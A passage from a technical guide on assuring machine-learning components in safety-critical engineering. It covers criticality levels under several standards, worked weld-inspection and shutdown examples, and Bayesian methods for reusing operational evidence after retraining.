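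A check that uses a different method usually shares fewer of the component's weaknesses. Ultrasound can find some cracks that are nearly invisible on a radiograph because of their angle, and a hand calculation of the stress in a bracket does not depend on the 500 simulations used to train the surrogate. But the two methods may still share an input. If the design file gives half the true load, the surrogate and the hand calculation will both give a stress that is far too low.

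Inspectors who check a network's results can gradually stop judging the welds for themselves. Only one in 467 of the welds that the invented incumbent passes is cracked, so an inspector who re-examines them will almost always find that the network was right. Suppose the inspector comes to accept four out of five of these welds without really looking, and still misses 10% of the cracks in the rest. The inspector then misses 82% of the cracks that reach them, and the pair misses 8.2% of all cracks instead of 1%, although the signed reports look the same as before.

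The box-sorting game run by Bansal and colleagues gives some evidence that how carefully people check a tool depends on its past record. But the game was short and the workers were not inspectors, so it does not show how quickly a professional's attention would fade.

People can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Pilot A first rated the F-15 with a frozen stabilator at 5 for precise tracking. On a later flight, with the same failure and no help from the networks, the pilot's rating improved to 3. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes explain that the pilots had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, partly by moving the stick diagonally without realising it. An operator who quietly corrects a drifting controller can similarly keep its output looking normal until someone less experienced takes over.

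A yard can measure its second check directly by mixing radiographs of known cracks into the inspector's normal work. These should include the cracks the network missed, because those are the ones the inspector has to catch. The incumbent network missed 20 cracks in the test. Even if the inspector found all 20, the inspector's true miss rate on such cracks could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Taking the network's own miss rate as exactly 10%, the yard could claim only that the two together miss fewer than 1.4% of cracks.

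## How much checking does each level of criticality call for?

Suppose a weld network and an inspector together miss up to 1.4% of cracks. In a garden gate, a missed crack is a nuisance, but in a pressure vessel it could kill someone. Criticality has three parts: how severe the harm is, how far the decision rests on the component, and the chance that something else catches the error. They multiply:

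expected harm from one wrong output = cost of the harm × chance that the decision follows the output × chance that nothing later catches it

The formula does not include how often the component is wrong. Halving the error rate makes the component safer to use, but each remaining error does as much harm as before, so a better test score does not lower the criticality.

The table applies the formula to one crack that the network has wrongly classified as sound. It uses the £49,000 that Di Francesco and colleagues assigned to a missed crack and the invented inspectors from earlier examples.

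| How the yard works | Chance that the yard passes the weld | Expected cost of the error |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector examines every image, and misses cracks independently of the network | 10% | £4,900 |
| The same, but faint cracks are hard for both | 28% | £13,720 |
| The inspector has come to trust the network and skims | 82% | £40,180 |
| Nobody examines the images that the network passes | 100% | £49,000 |

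If a later pressure test finds half of the cracked welds, each cost halves. The network is the same in every row, but its criticality varies tenfold.

The criticality of the surrogate model for stress can vary even more. It is low when an engineer always runs the full simulation, and far higher if a crane's computer uses the model's estimate to decide whether a lift can go ahead, without anyone seeing that estimate. Engineers therefore have to assign a criticality level to each use of a model.

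Adelard divides the second part of criticality, autonomy, into four levels: information, advice, limited control and full autonomy. It counts AI used in design and predictive maintenance as advice. People can often check information against another source, but working out the reasons behind advice is much harder.

### Levels for systems

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades each safety function by how much risk it has to remove. A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Suppose the pressure in a gas tank would run out of control once in 10 years, and the operator can accept a burst once in 20,000 years. The highest acceptable probability of failure on demand is then:

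(1 / 20,000) ÷ (1 / 10) = 1 in 2,000

The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that rarely have to act, SIL 1 covers failure probabilities from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100, and each further level is ten times stricter. A limit of 1 in 2,000 falls in SIL 3. If the tank also has a relief valve that fails once in 100 demands, the shutdown can be allowed to fail once in 20, which is SIL 1. The lower level is enough only if the same cause is unlikely to disable both the valve and the shutdown. Higher levels also require stricter methods of design, testing and independent assessment.

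Failure probability is hard to calculate for software, so some schemes grade software by the consequences of failure and the safeguards in place. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, which writes standards for European space projects, applies the categories for ordinary space software to learning components.

| Worst effect of a failure | No other safeguard | With a suitable safeguard |
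|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as a death | A | B |
| Critical, such as a temporarily disabling injury or the loss of a mission | B | C |
| Major degradation of the mission | C | D |
| Minor or negligible | D | – |

The safeguard can be hardware, software or an operating procedure, and it lowers the category by one step. A software safeguard takes the category that the function would have had without it. For example, a learning component in a catastrophic function can be in category B only if any software that guards it is in category A. The strictest work then goes into the safeguard, which is usually the simpler part. The handbook's scope excludes category A, so it gives no basis for using a learning component as the only protection against a death, or as the software that guards another component in that role.

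The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (TR 5469, 2024) offers a scheme specifically for AI, which begins with the component's role.

| Usage level | Role of the component | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make automatic decisions | Orders a shutdown |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | Reports a suspect pressure sensor |
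| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | Suggests the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Helps to develop a safety function that does not decide automatically | Suggests the layout of an alarm display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Controls the tank, and so affects how often a shutdown is needed |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Writes energy reports on a separate computer |

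The scheme then sorts components into three technology classes. Developers can build and review a Class I component under existing safety standards. For Class II, they need additional methods of design and testing. For Class III, ISO/IEC knew of no methods that would reduce the risk enough when the document came out, so in effect these components can be used only at level D. A neural network's code libraries can be in Class I, while its learned model is more likely to be in Class II or III. Learning in service is possible only at level D.

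This works better for ruling uses out than for setting the amount of work. For Class II, the decision table gives the same entry, "appropriate set of requirements", at every level from A1 to C, so developers have to work out how the sets should differ. The scheme also covers only electronic safety systems and the tools used to develop them. Strictly, it does not apply to a component that sizes a beam or inspects a weld, although a yard can borrow its categories.

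### Levels for tools

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 grades a software tool by whether a fault in it could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one, and by how confident the engineers are that they would prevent or detect that fault. If the tool could neither introduce nor miss such an error, or if confidence is high, it gets tool confidence level 1 and needs no qualification. Otherwise, medium confidence gives level 2 and low confidence gives level 3. At levels 2 and 3, the choice of qualification methods also depends on how dangerous a failure of the part would be.

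DO-330, the aviation standard for tools, has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. Its companion, DO-178C, assigns a level based on what the tool could do wrong and the worst effect of a failure in the flight software.

| What the tool could do | Catastrophic | Hazardous | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
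| Miss an error, where engineers rely on the tool to drop or reduce other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with the other checks still in place | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, the user mainly has to show that the tool does what they need, while at TQL-1 the developers face requirements about as strict as those for the most critical flight software.

The second and third rows can describe the same tool. If engineers stop doing another check because of the tool's results, the tool's level rises from TQL-5 to TQL-4 in the two most severe categories. In the other two, it stays at TQL-5 even though the engineers have dropped a check.

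Both schemes require less work on a tool if someone checks its output, which suits learning components. But the evidence applies to a particular version and use, so engineers have to renew it whenever they retrain the component.

### Guidance for learning components

Bureau Veritas uses two scales to grade how work is divided between the system and people. The first has five degrees of automation, from A0, where a human operates everything, to A4, where the system acts alone and informs the operator only in an emergency. The second has four degrees of oversight, from H1, where a human initiates each action, to H4, where people intervene only after an incident. The system's owner decides how often the system should log its behaviour, based on its risk class, degree of automation and operating conditions.

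Other requirements are the same at every level. Every update has to go through each stage of the life cycle, from data checks to evaluation, and a change in the conditions of use requires a new approval. The owner proposes the performance limits, and Bureau Veritas can reject them. It gives a maximum error rate of 30% as an example of a limit that may be too lax.

ECSS recommends at least a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. Failures of a learning component include giving no answer, a wrong answer, a late answer or one in the wrong format. Engineers can do most of this analysis before anyone has chosen a model, because the consequences depend on what the rest of the system does with the output.

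The handbook's rule of thumb for accuracy is less helpful. It is that developers should aim for an F1 score above 0.9 and discard models below 0.8, although the handbook adds that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application and its criticality. The F1 score combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are real. The invented weld network finds 90% of cracks and falsely flags 5% of sound welds. Its F1 score is 0.92 on a test set with equal numbers of cracked and sound welds, but 0.41 on the yard's production, where 2% of welds are cracked. Whether the network passes therefore depends on the mix of test images. The rule also doesn't account for how serious a missed crack would be.

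Adelard focuses on how developers can justify using a component at all. They can argue that its failures are tolerable, that something else prevents those failures from causing harm, or that the component removes larger risks than it creates. The first argument can work if simple software or a physical stop limits the outputs to a range where every value is safe. But Adelard points out that a random number generator would also be safe within those limits, so developers still have to show that the component does something useful. Adelard suggests starting with uses that don't affect safety, and developing ways to assure limited control before attempting full autonomy.

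### A schedule for three tasks

The following schedule is an illustration, not a requirement of any standard. It rests on four principles:

- Before release, test for the errors that nothing else will catch.
- At each update, repeat every test whose result could depend on the component.
- In service, check often enough to notice a loss before the harm passes an agreed limit.
- Withdraw the component when an assumption behind its level stops being true.

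| | Beam size, recalculated by hand | Triage of weld images | Automatic shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Compare 30 past jobs for strength and weight | Test on about 600 cracked welds, allowing 6 misses | Try to make the component block the fixed shutdown |
| At each update | Repeat the 30 jobs | Reset the threshold, then repeat the test alongside the old version | Repeat all the blocking tests and replay past incidents |
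| In service | Record every hand calculation and plant 20 errors a year | Use 20 cracked test pieces a week and inspect one in ten passed images | Count shutdowns and test the fixed system regularly |
| Withdraw if | Someone skips the hand calculation, or most suggestions fail | The alarm goes off, or equipment changes without a new test | The fixed shutdown has to act twice in a year |

An AI component suggests a steel beam for a 6-metre span that carries 20 kN per metre, and the engineer checks it by hand. The greatest bending moment is 20 × 6² / 8 = 90 kN·m. Dividing this by the beam's section modulus of 557 cm³ (a measure of how well its shape resists bending) gives a stress of 162 N/mm². The limit is 160 N/mm², so the engineer rejects the beam and picks the next size up.

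The hand calculation catches weak beams but not needlessly heavy ones. A beam with twice the modulus would pass and might waste 100 kg of steel. The test on past jobs therefore has to compare weights too. The engineer should also take the load for the hand calculation from the original drawing, so that the calculation and the AI component do not share a wrong input.

The component does not have to be right very often to save time. If a good suggestion saves 30 minutes and a bad one wastes 20, the component saves time overall as long as fewer than 60% of its suggestions are bad. Thirty jobs are enough to distinguish a component that fails 20% of the time from one that fails 60% of the time. Adelard similarly accepts that a design tool may have a high failure rate if conventional methods can identify its good designs.

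After an update, the yard only has to repeat the 30 jobs, because the update cannot change the hand calculation. In service, every hand calculation also provides a label without extra work. The larger risk is that engineers stop calculating carefully. A colleague can test for this by planting 20 undersized beams among the suggestions and removing any that get through before anyone orders steel. As with the weld inspector, even if the engineers catch all 20, their true miss rate could be as high as 14%.

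In weld-image triage, a person examines only the images that the network flags, so nobody checks the ones it passes. The invented network passed 9,330 of 10,000 images, including 20 with cracks. At £49,000 each, those cracks would cost £980,000, or £105 per passed image. If an inspector can examine an image for £40, the yard would lose money by leaving the passed images unchecked, even if the network performed exactly as it did in the test, and monitoring would not fix that.

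Suppose the yard makes the network more cautious, so that it passes only 5,000 images and misses 2 of the 200 cracks. Triage now saves £200,000 in inspections, enough to cover about four missed cracks, or 2% of the total. However, two misses in 200 could still come from a true miss rate of about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, the yard would need to test the network on about 600 cracked welds and find no more than 6 misses. The 2% limit counts only money. If a failed weld could kill someone, the yard would need a much stricter limit or a person to check every image.

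Retraining can shift the probabilities that the network assigns, so the developers should reset the threshold, using other images, before they repeat the test.

Suppose the yard wants its in-service checks to detect a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 4% before the extra misses cost £100,000. With 200 radiographs and 4 cracked welds a week, such a rise would cost about £5,900 a week. A cumulative-sum test with its alarm set at 7 needs about 270 radiographs of cracked test pieces to detect it. At 20 of these radiographs a week, detection would take about 14 weeks, and the extra misses would cost roughly £80,000.

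The yard still needs a sample of passed images from production. Sampling one in ten gives about 520 images a year. If none of them shows a crack, the share of cracked welds among passed images is below about 0.6%. That limit is more than seven times the share the yard can accept, so the sample would reveal a gross failure but could not confirm that the network is good enough.

If the yard withdraws the network, inspectors have to examine another 100 images a week, so the yard needs to keep enough people who can still do the work. Adelard lists the ability to do the task by hand among the skills that operators of AI systems need.

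The tank's shutdown may fail no more than once in 2,000 demands. Developers would need thousands of failure-free tests of a single version before giving this role to a learning component. Under the schedule, a fixed pressure limit with simple logic triggers the shutdown instead. The learning component may stop the feed earlier if it detects a developing problem, but it cannot keep the valve open. This arrangement moves the component from level A1 to level C in ISO/IEC's scheme.

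Nothing else would catch an error that disables the fixed shutdown, so before release engineers should freeze the component, disconnect it, make it send extreme values and flood the network with its messages. The valve must close in time in every case. Engineers repeat these tests after each update and also replay recordings of past incidents to see how often the new version would stop the feed needlessly. Adelard warns that too many needless shutdowns can cancel out the benefit of detecting problems earlier.

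Level C still needs monitoring in service. Operators might run the tank at a higher pressure because the component usually stops the feed in time. If an update makes the component worse and the fixed shutdown has to act once a year instead of once in ten years, a burst becomes ten times as likely, even though the shutdown works as well as before. Counting the shutdown's activations would reveal the change. At the expected rate of one in ten years, two activations in the same year would happen by chance less than once in 200 years, so if that happens the yard should withdraw the component and investigate.

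### Coarse levels and creeping use

The failure limits of two SIL 3 functions can differ by a factor of almost ten. ECSS's table has a similar problem, because a safeguard that catches nearly every error lowers the category by only one step, the same as one that barely meets the requirements.

People can also disagree about which level applies. In one Bureau Veritas example, a system recommends maintenance and an operator verifies the recommendations. Bureau Veritas classifies this as A0 and H4, but by its own definitions, a system that gives recommendations is A1, and H4 means that people intervene only after an incident.

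Criticality levels are still useful for setting minimum checks, because they keep teams from debating on each project whether to do them. Within a level, engineers can calculate the amount of checking from the expected harm, as in the weld example.

Another objection is that people tend to rely on a tool more over time, for example when inspectors begin to skim, and no new version prompts a review of its criticality level. The team should write down the assumptions behind the level at the start and look for signs that they no longer hold. If hand calculations used to take 20 minutes and now take three, someone is probably no longer doing them properly. Bureau Veritas recommends monitoring how far operators rely on a system. Adelard recommends deciding in advance how often to repeat the risk analysis, which would catch gradual changes with no obvious starting date.

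### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects to how ISO/IEC's document describes AI, as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses it to infer something, such as a prediction. The algorithm is much like ordinary software and has to be correct, but it has no safety role of its own. Ladkin compares this with adaptive control, including NASA's F-15, where the learning part belongs to the controller. It produces commands instead of predictions, and a wrong command can cause harm directly. He concludes that the document does not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers.

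Part of the disagreement comes from the word "model", which Ladkin takes to mean a representation of the aircraft and its surroundings. If it instead means the network's learned weights, and the algorithm is the code that computes with them, the F-15's network fits the description fairly well. He also acknowledges that prediction is only ISO/IEC's example of an output, so a command could be another. His criticism concerns only the description of AI, not the usage levels.

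But the F-15 also shows a weakness in the usage levels. Level D requires that a component cannot interfere with the safety functions, but those functions may not cover every danger the component can create. The F-15's networks kept learning in flight, which ISO/IEC allows only at level D. They arguably met the conditions for that level, because they could not disable the monitors, but the monitors apparently did not react to the roll oscillation that the networks helped to cause.

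Engineers need a hazard analysis to find such gaps. Ladkin suggests it should establish that an adaptive controller is accurate for every input in its operating range, and that a query-answering model is accurate for the queries it will actually receive.

### More tests, or no learning component?

At low and moderate levels, more testing can be enough. The yard could collect 600 cracked welds over a few years or make test pieces. At high levels, the number of tests soon exceeds what anyone can run, and a retrained version may need them all again. Adelard expects that AI will not be an option in some highly critical uses. ECSS's exclusion of category A and ISO/IEC's position on Class III are consistent with this view. These are expert judgements about what engineers can currently demonstrate rather than findings from accident data.

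Excluding a component can also lead to deaths. If a robot can do a job in a radioactive area, ruling out AI may mean sending a person instead. Adelard accepts that sparing a person this danger can justify using a component that sometimes fails, provided its failures, and the work of recovering from them, are not far more dangerous than the original job. The case is weak if conventional equipment can do the work reliably, because the learning component then adds an easily avoidable risk.

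In some roles, such as recognising a person in a robot's path, no conventional safeguard like a simple pressure limit can replace the AI component. Engineers can then reduce the component's criticality by changing the surroundings. If the robot moves slowly inside a locked enclosure and loses power when the gate opens, it no longer depends on its camera to protect people. Its developers still have to show that the robot does its job well enough to be worth having.

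## Does the safe record of the old version count for the new one?

Suppose a plant uses a learning component to shut down a machine when it recognises the start of a fault, and for years the component has worked every time it was needed. Engineers call such a record operational evidence. After retraining the component, the developers would like to keep counting the old record, because a new one can take a long time to collect.

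### Starting the count again

If a component fails on a fraction p of demands, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the number of failure-free tests that supports a limit of p with 95% confidence:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Limit on the probability of failure on demand | Failure-free tests | Time at ten minutes a test, day and night |
|---|---|---|
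| 0.1 | 29 | 5 hours |
| 0.01 | 299 | 2 days |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 3 weeks |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 7 months |

The tests have to resemble real demands and all be run on the same version. About 4,740 tests with one failure would still support a limit of 0.001. But if the developers retrain the component to fix that failure, the new version has no tests. A safety integrity level also requires more than passing tests.

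If every update restarts the count, a plant cannot have both frequent updates and a demanding claim. At ten minutes a test, a component with a limit of 0.0001 would need seven months of continuous testing for each update. A simulator can be much faster (29,956 one-second simulations take about eight hours), but the claim then depends on how closely the simulator matches the plant.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508 accepts experience from past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think one could reasonably call this too strict, since a small change rarely ruins a system's reliability. In their view, the old record is still relevant, but a little less so, and it is difficult to work out how much less.

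### Beliefs an engineer can defend

Engineers can use Bayesian inference to give partial weight to evidence from the old version. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and update it as test results arrive. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a rare failure, and when the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior.

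In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that this component fails at most once in 10,000 demands". A mathematician then works out which prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

For a single system, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derive this worst case. Let θ be the engineer's confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, and p the limit they want to claim. After n failure-free tests:

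confidence in the limit = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The worst prior puts probability θ on ε, the highest value the belief allows, and the rest just above p, because a component that only slightly exceeds the limit is the hardest unacceptable one to detect. With θ = 90%, ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.001, the engineer needs 830 failure-free tests for 95% confidence, instead of the 2,995 needed without a prior belief. With θ = 10%, the engineer needs 5,710, so a weak belief can require more tests than having no prior belief.

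The 95% also means something different in each method. In the simple count, a component over the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing. Here, given the engineer's beliefs, there is at least a 95% chance that the component is within the limit.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that different claims have different worst priors. An engineer who reuses the worst prior for one claim to support another may get an optimistic answer rather than a conservative one.

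### A replacement that is probably better

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to two systems. It assumes that the old and new systems do the same job in the same surroundings and that successive demands are independent. The engineer knows something about the old system's failure probability and has confidence c that the new system's is no higher. The claim concerns the new system's expected failure probability, the average over all the values the engineer still considers possible.

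Suppose the engineer is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is 11%, because these beliefs do not rule out a system that always fails. Ten failure-free tests reduce it to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to about 0.1%. More tests can never reduce it below 0.1%, because the beliefs allow both systems to fail exactly once in 1,000 demands and give no reason to expect a lower rate.

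To get below that floor, the engineer has to say how likely it is that the old system was much better than the limit. Littlewood and colleagues try a full probability distribution for the old system's failure rate, with an average of 1 failure in 1,000 demands.

| Failure-free tests of the new system | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 2,000 |
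| 10,000 | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 7,400 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 38,000 |
| Best possible | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 99,000 | No limit |

(The last column uses a slightly different distribution with the same average.)

A small doubt hardly affects modest claims, but it limits how demanding a claim can be. With 10% doubt, the new system is worse, under the worst prior, in precisely the cases where the old one was excellent, so the best tenth of the old system's distribution adds no support for the new one. In another example, with 90% confidence, the engineer needs 100,000 tests to claim an expected failure probability of 0.000114. With the simple count, only 40,394 tests would be needed to support that figure as a limit, even at 99% confidence. The two claims are not quite the same, but the old system's record has clearly not reduced the testing needed.

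An engineer who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one can still be misled. Suppose the engineer thinks the old system fails either once in 100 demands or once in 10,000, with even odds. Starting with the same odds for the new system seems cautious. After 1,000 tests without a failure, its expected failure probability would be about 1 in 10,000, because a system that fails once in 100 demands would almost certainly have failed by then.

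But suppose the replacement would turn a bad system into a middling one that fails once in 1,000 demands, and leave a good one unchanged. This still satisfies the "no worse" assumption, but a middling system has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests. The expected failure probability is now 3.6 in 10,000, because the improvement has made the bad case harder to detect by testing. Littlewood and colleagues prove that, in general, using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one is too optimistic.

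The results are much better if the engineer has some confidence that the old system has no faults at all. With 50% confidence in this, added to the beliefs in the first example, 10,000 failure-free tests give an expected failure probability of 1 in 27,000. Engineers can sometimes defend such confidence for simple protective logic, but it would be hard to defend for a weld network that missed 20 of 200 cracks.

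### From vehicles to a shutdown

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving vehicles. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the simple count, a vehicle would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the vehicle is 100 times safer needs only 69 million.

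The developers then replace the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old version's 69 million miles count in full and the new version needs no more. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

The same formula applies to the plant's shutdown. In this invented case, the old version has passed 830 tests, and the engineer was 90% sure from the start that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands. The plant wants 95% confidence that the new version fails at most once in 1,000 demands.

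| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Failure-free tests it still needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 242 |
| 95% | 912 |
| 90% | 1,455 |
| 80% | 2,190 |
| 50% | 3,703 |

If an engineer could defend the original 90% belief directly for the new version, they would need 830 tests without using the old version's record. The old record therefore saves work only if the engineer is at least about 95% sure that the update did no harm.

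A longer record for the old version reduces the number of tests the new one needs, but only up to a point. At 95% confidence, the new version needs 912 tests if the old one passed 830, about 560 if it passed 3,000, and about 1,230 if it passed 10,000. Zhao and colleagues call this effect "too good to be true". A component that fails once in 10,000 demands has only a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests, so passing them all suggests that the old version was close to perfect. The 5% doubt includes the possibility that the old version was near-perfect and the new one is just over the limit, and the longer record makes this more likely.

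The result also depends on how the belief that the new version is no worse is worded, and Salako and colleagues compare several wordings. Suppose the old version has completed 75.5 million runs without failure, the new one has no runs yet, and the limit is 1 failure in 100 million runs. The engineer is 90% sure that each version is 100 times better than the limit. If the engineer is also 95% sure that the new version is no worse, their formulas give about 92% confidence that it meets the limit. If the engineer is instead 95% sure that the new version is no worse and the old one met the limit, the confidence is about 95%. Salako and colleagues warn against choosing a wording because it gives the best answer, since the evidence has to support the belief as worded.

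They also find that the belief in improvement can be useless. If the engineer is 90% sure that each version meets its target but only 80% sure that the new one is no worse, the second belief has no effect on the result.

### Two papers from August 2026

The most recent work deals with new surroundings rather than new versions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a vehicle that has driven safely through a winter and now faces a summer in the same city. Difficult conditions make up 14% of the winter's driving and 9% of the summer's. They use this difference to justify 90% confidence that summer is no worse. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence that the vehicle fails at most once in 1,000 scenarios is 84.4% with no winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that those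 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

These percentages seem too high for a worst case. The assessor's stated beliefs are 80% confidence in each season that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse. The following prior satisfies all of them:

- 70%: the vehicle fails once in 10,000 scenarios in both seasons.
- 10%: it never fails in winter and slightly exceeds the limit in summer.
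- 10%: it slightly exceeds the limit in both.
- 10%: it always fails in winter and fails once in 10,000 scenarios in summer.

With the 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, this prior gives only 84.7% confidence, so the true worst-case confidence can't be higher. The estimate of 120 scenarios is therefore doubtful, although the finding that the benefit levels off agrees with the earlier work. The vehicle's software also stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

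The other paper, Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), concerns records that lack detail. It studies a classifier that can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Whether the record distinguishes between these two errors makes no difference if there have been no failures, but it can matter a great deal after a single one.

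Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the classifier's total error rate meets its target, but has no evidence about how the errors divide between false alarms and missed dangers. If the log records one error without its type, enough failure-free operation afterwards will restore the assessor's confidence. But if the log records the error as a false alarm, then in the worst case, a classifier that meets the target would make errors only by missing dangers. The false alarm would then prove that this classifier does not meet the target, and no amount of later success could restore confidence.

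The assessor can avoid this dead end with evidence that even a good classifier makes both kinds of error at some minimum rate. Even then, recovery can take about 1,000 times as many failure-free cases as one would estimate from a log that omits the type of error. Leaving out the type therefore makes the result look safer, even with a conservative method. A plant should record the type of each failure from the first day, because this information may be impossible to reconstruct later.

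The same paper tests the assumption that successive cases are independent. A camera that checks the same easy scene thousands of times builds a long safe record, but that record is weak evidence of how it will handle difficult scenes. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, confidence rises at first as the record grows, then eventually falls. Salako and Muhammad also limit their results to the period between significant updates, and they count further training and a changed decision threshold as such updates.

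### Keeping parts of the safety argument

Engineers can also reuse old work without calculating a probability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Retraining may invalidate the case, and current practice would then require a new one. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues propose keeping the parts of the old case that retraining does not affect (*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*).

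Their process has three stages. During initial development, the team writes the safety case and builds monitors for its assumptions. For example, if the case for a speech recogniser assumes adult voices, a monitor checks for other voices. The second stage starts when a monitor raises an alarm or the developers want a change. People then assess which parts of the case are affected and decide what to do. They may restrict how the system operates instead of retraining it. In the last stage, the developers retrain as little of the model as they can, reassess the affected parts of the case, and update the monitors.

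The yard might divide its own safety case like this after retraining the weld network on a new contractor's radiographs.

| Part of the argument | After retraining |
|---|---|
| What a missed crack can cause | Keep |
| The miss rate the yard can accept | Keep, unless the welds have a new use |
| Labels on the old radiographs | Keep, unless the client has changed the limits |
| Labels on the new radiographs | Assess for the first time |
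| How well the network performs | Test again |
| Assumptions behind the monitors | Review |

Picardi and colleagues suggest that developers may not need new assurance work on "frozen" portions of a model, meaning weights that retraining leaves alone. This could save weeks of work, but it does little to show whether the new version is reliable, because the model's answers can change even when some weights don't. In the two-weight stress model, training left w₂ unchanged, yet the model no longer gave the right answer for the heated bracket. Picardi and colleagues acknowledged in their 2023 paper that they did not yet have a strategy for partly assuring models that learn in increments.

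### Can a retrained component be "no worse"?

Both routes depend on knowing what an update has left intact. For conservative Bayesian inference, a few negative flips do not rule out "no worse", because the belief concerns the total failure probability:

new failure probability = old failure probability + negative flips − positive flips

Each term is a share of demands. An update can only fix failures that the old version had, so positive flips cannot exceed the old failure probability. If a weld network misses 10% of cracks, an update that changes 12% of its answers on cracked welds could easily fix as many misses as it introduces.

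A very reliable component has few failures for an update to fix. Suppose the old version of a shutdown component fails on 0.05% of demands, or one in 2,000, and retraining changes its decision on 1% of demands. Those changes can fix failures on at most 0.05% of demands, so they must cause new failures on at least 0.95%. The new version then fails at least once in about 105 demands, roughly 19 times as often as the old one. An update to a component with a better record can therefore change fewer decisions before it is certain to make the component worse.

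Salako and colleagues list several reasons to be confident that a new version is an improvement, but retraining weakens most of them. One is that developers have fixed known faults, but retraining to fix one fault can also change answers on unrelated cases. Another is that the new version comes from a better process, such as training on more data. That is evidence about updates in general, and any one update may be an exception.

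A developer's history of updates could supply a figure. If 20 past updates all proved no worse, the true share of harmful updates could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 harmless updates in a row, each measured accurately, by the same arithmetic as for failure-free tests. For software fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure, since a fix is more likely to help than to harm, but they know of no case in which anyone has put a number on this belief in practice. In the shutdown example, 50% would mean 3,703 tests, so the engineer would do better to ignore the old version.

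Directly comparing the two versions, as in an acceptance test, gives better evidence but rarely reduces the testing needed for a protective function. If the engineer knows that every test demand calls for a shutdown, showing that the new version fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands takes no more tests than showing that the two versions disagree on fewer than 1 in 1,000.

The case for counting the old version's safe record is strongest when the new system can fail only where the old one did. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can also trigger the protective action. A plant could apply this to a learning component by keeping the old version alongside the new one and letting either order a shutdown. Every demand that the old version would have caught still leads to a shutdown, so its record counts almost in full for the pair. Some doubt remains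 because the added parts could interfere with the old ones.

In the weld example, if an inspector examines every weld that either network flags, the pair misses only the 10 cracks that both networks miss, compared with 20 for the incumbent alone and 24 for the candidate alone. But the pair also flags 560 sound welds, compared with 490 for the incumbent and 196 for the candidate. The yard therefore loses the reduction in false alarms, which may have been the reason for the update.

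The plant's safety claim can instead rest on a part that retraining does not change, such as a fixed pressure limit. Zhao and colleagues expect much of the prior confidence in a self-driving vehicle to come from such simple safety subsystems. The old record still does not carry over automatically, because a retrained component may create different dangers for the fixed part to handle.

If the plant installs the new version alone, the most useful thing left from the old version may be its recordings. The developers can replay every real demand through the new version if they saved the raw sensor data and the component's own actions did not affect what the sensors recorded before the shutdown. Each replay counts as a test of the new version unless the developers used that recording for training. If the owner has 300 such machines and each needs a shutdown once in ten years, it will take about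 ten years to record 299 demands, enough to support a limit of 1 in 100.

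## What do laws and standards require when a learning component changes?

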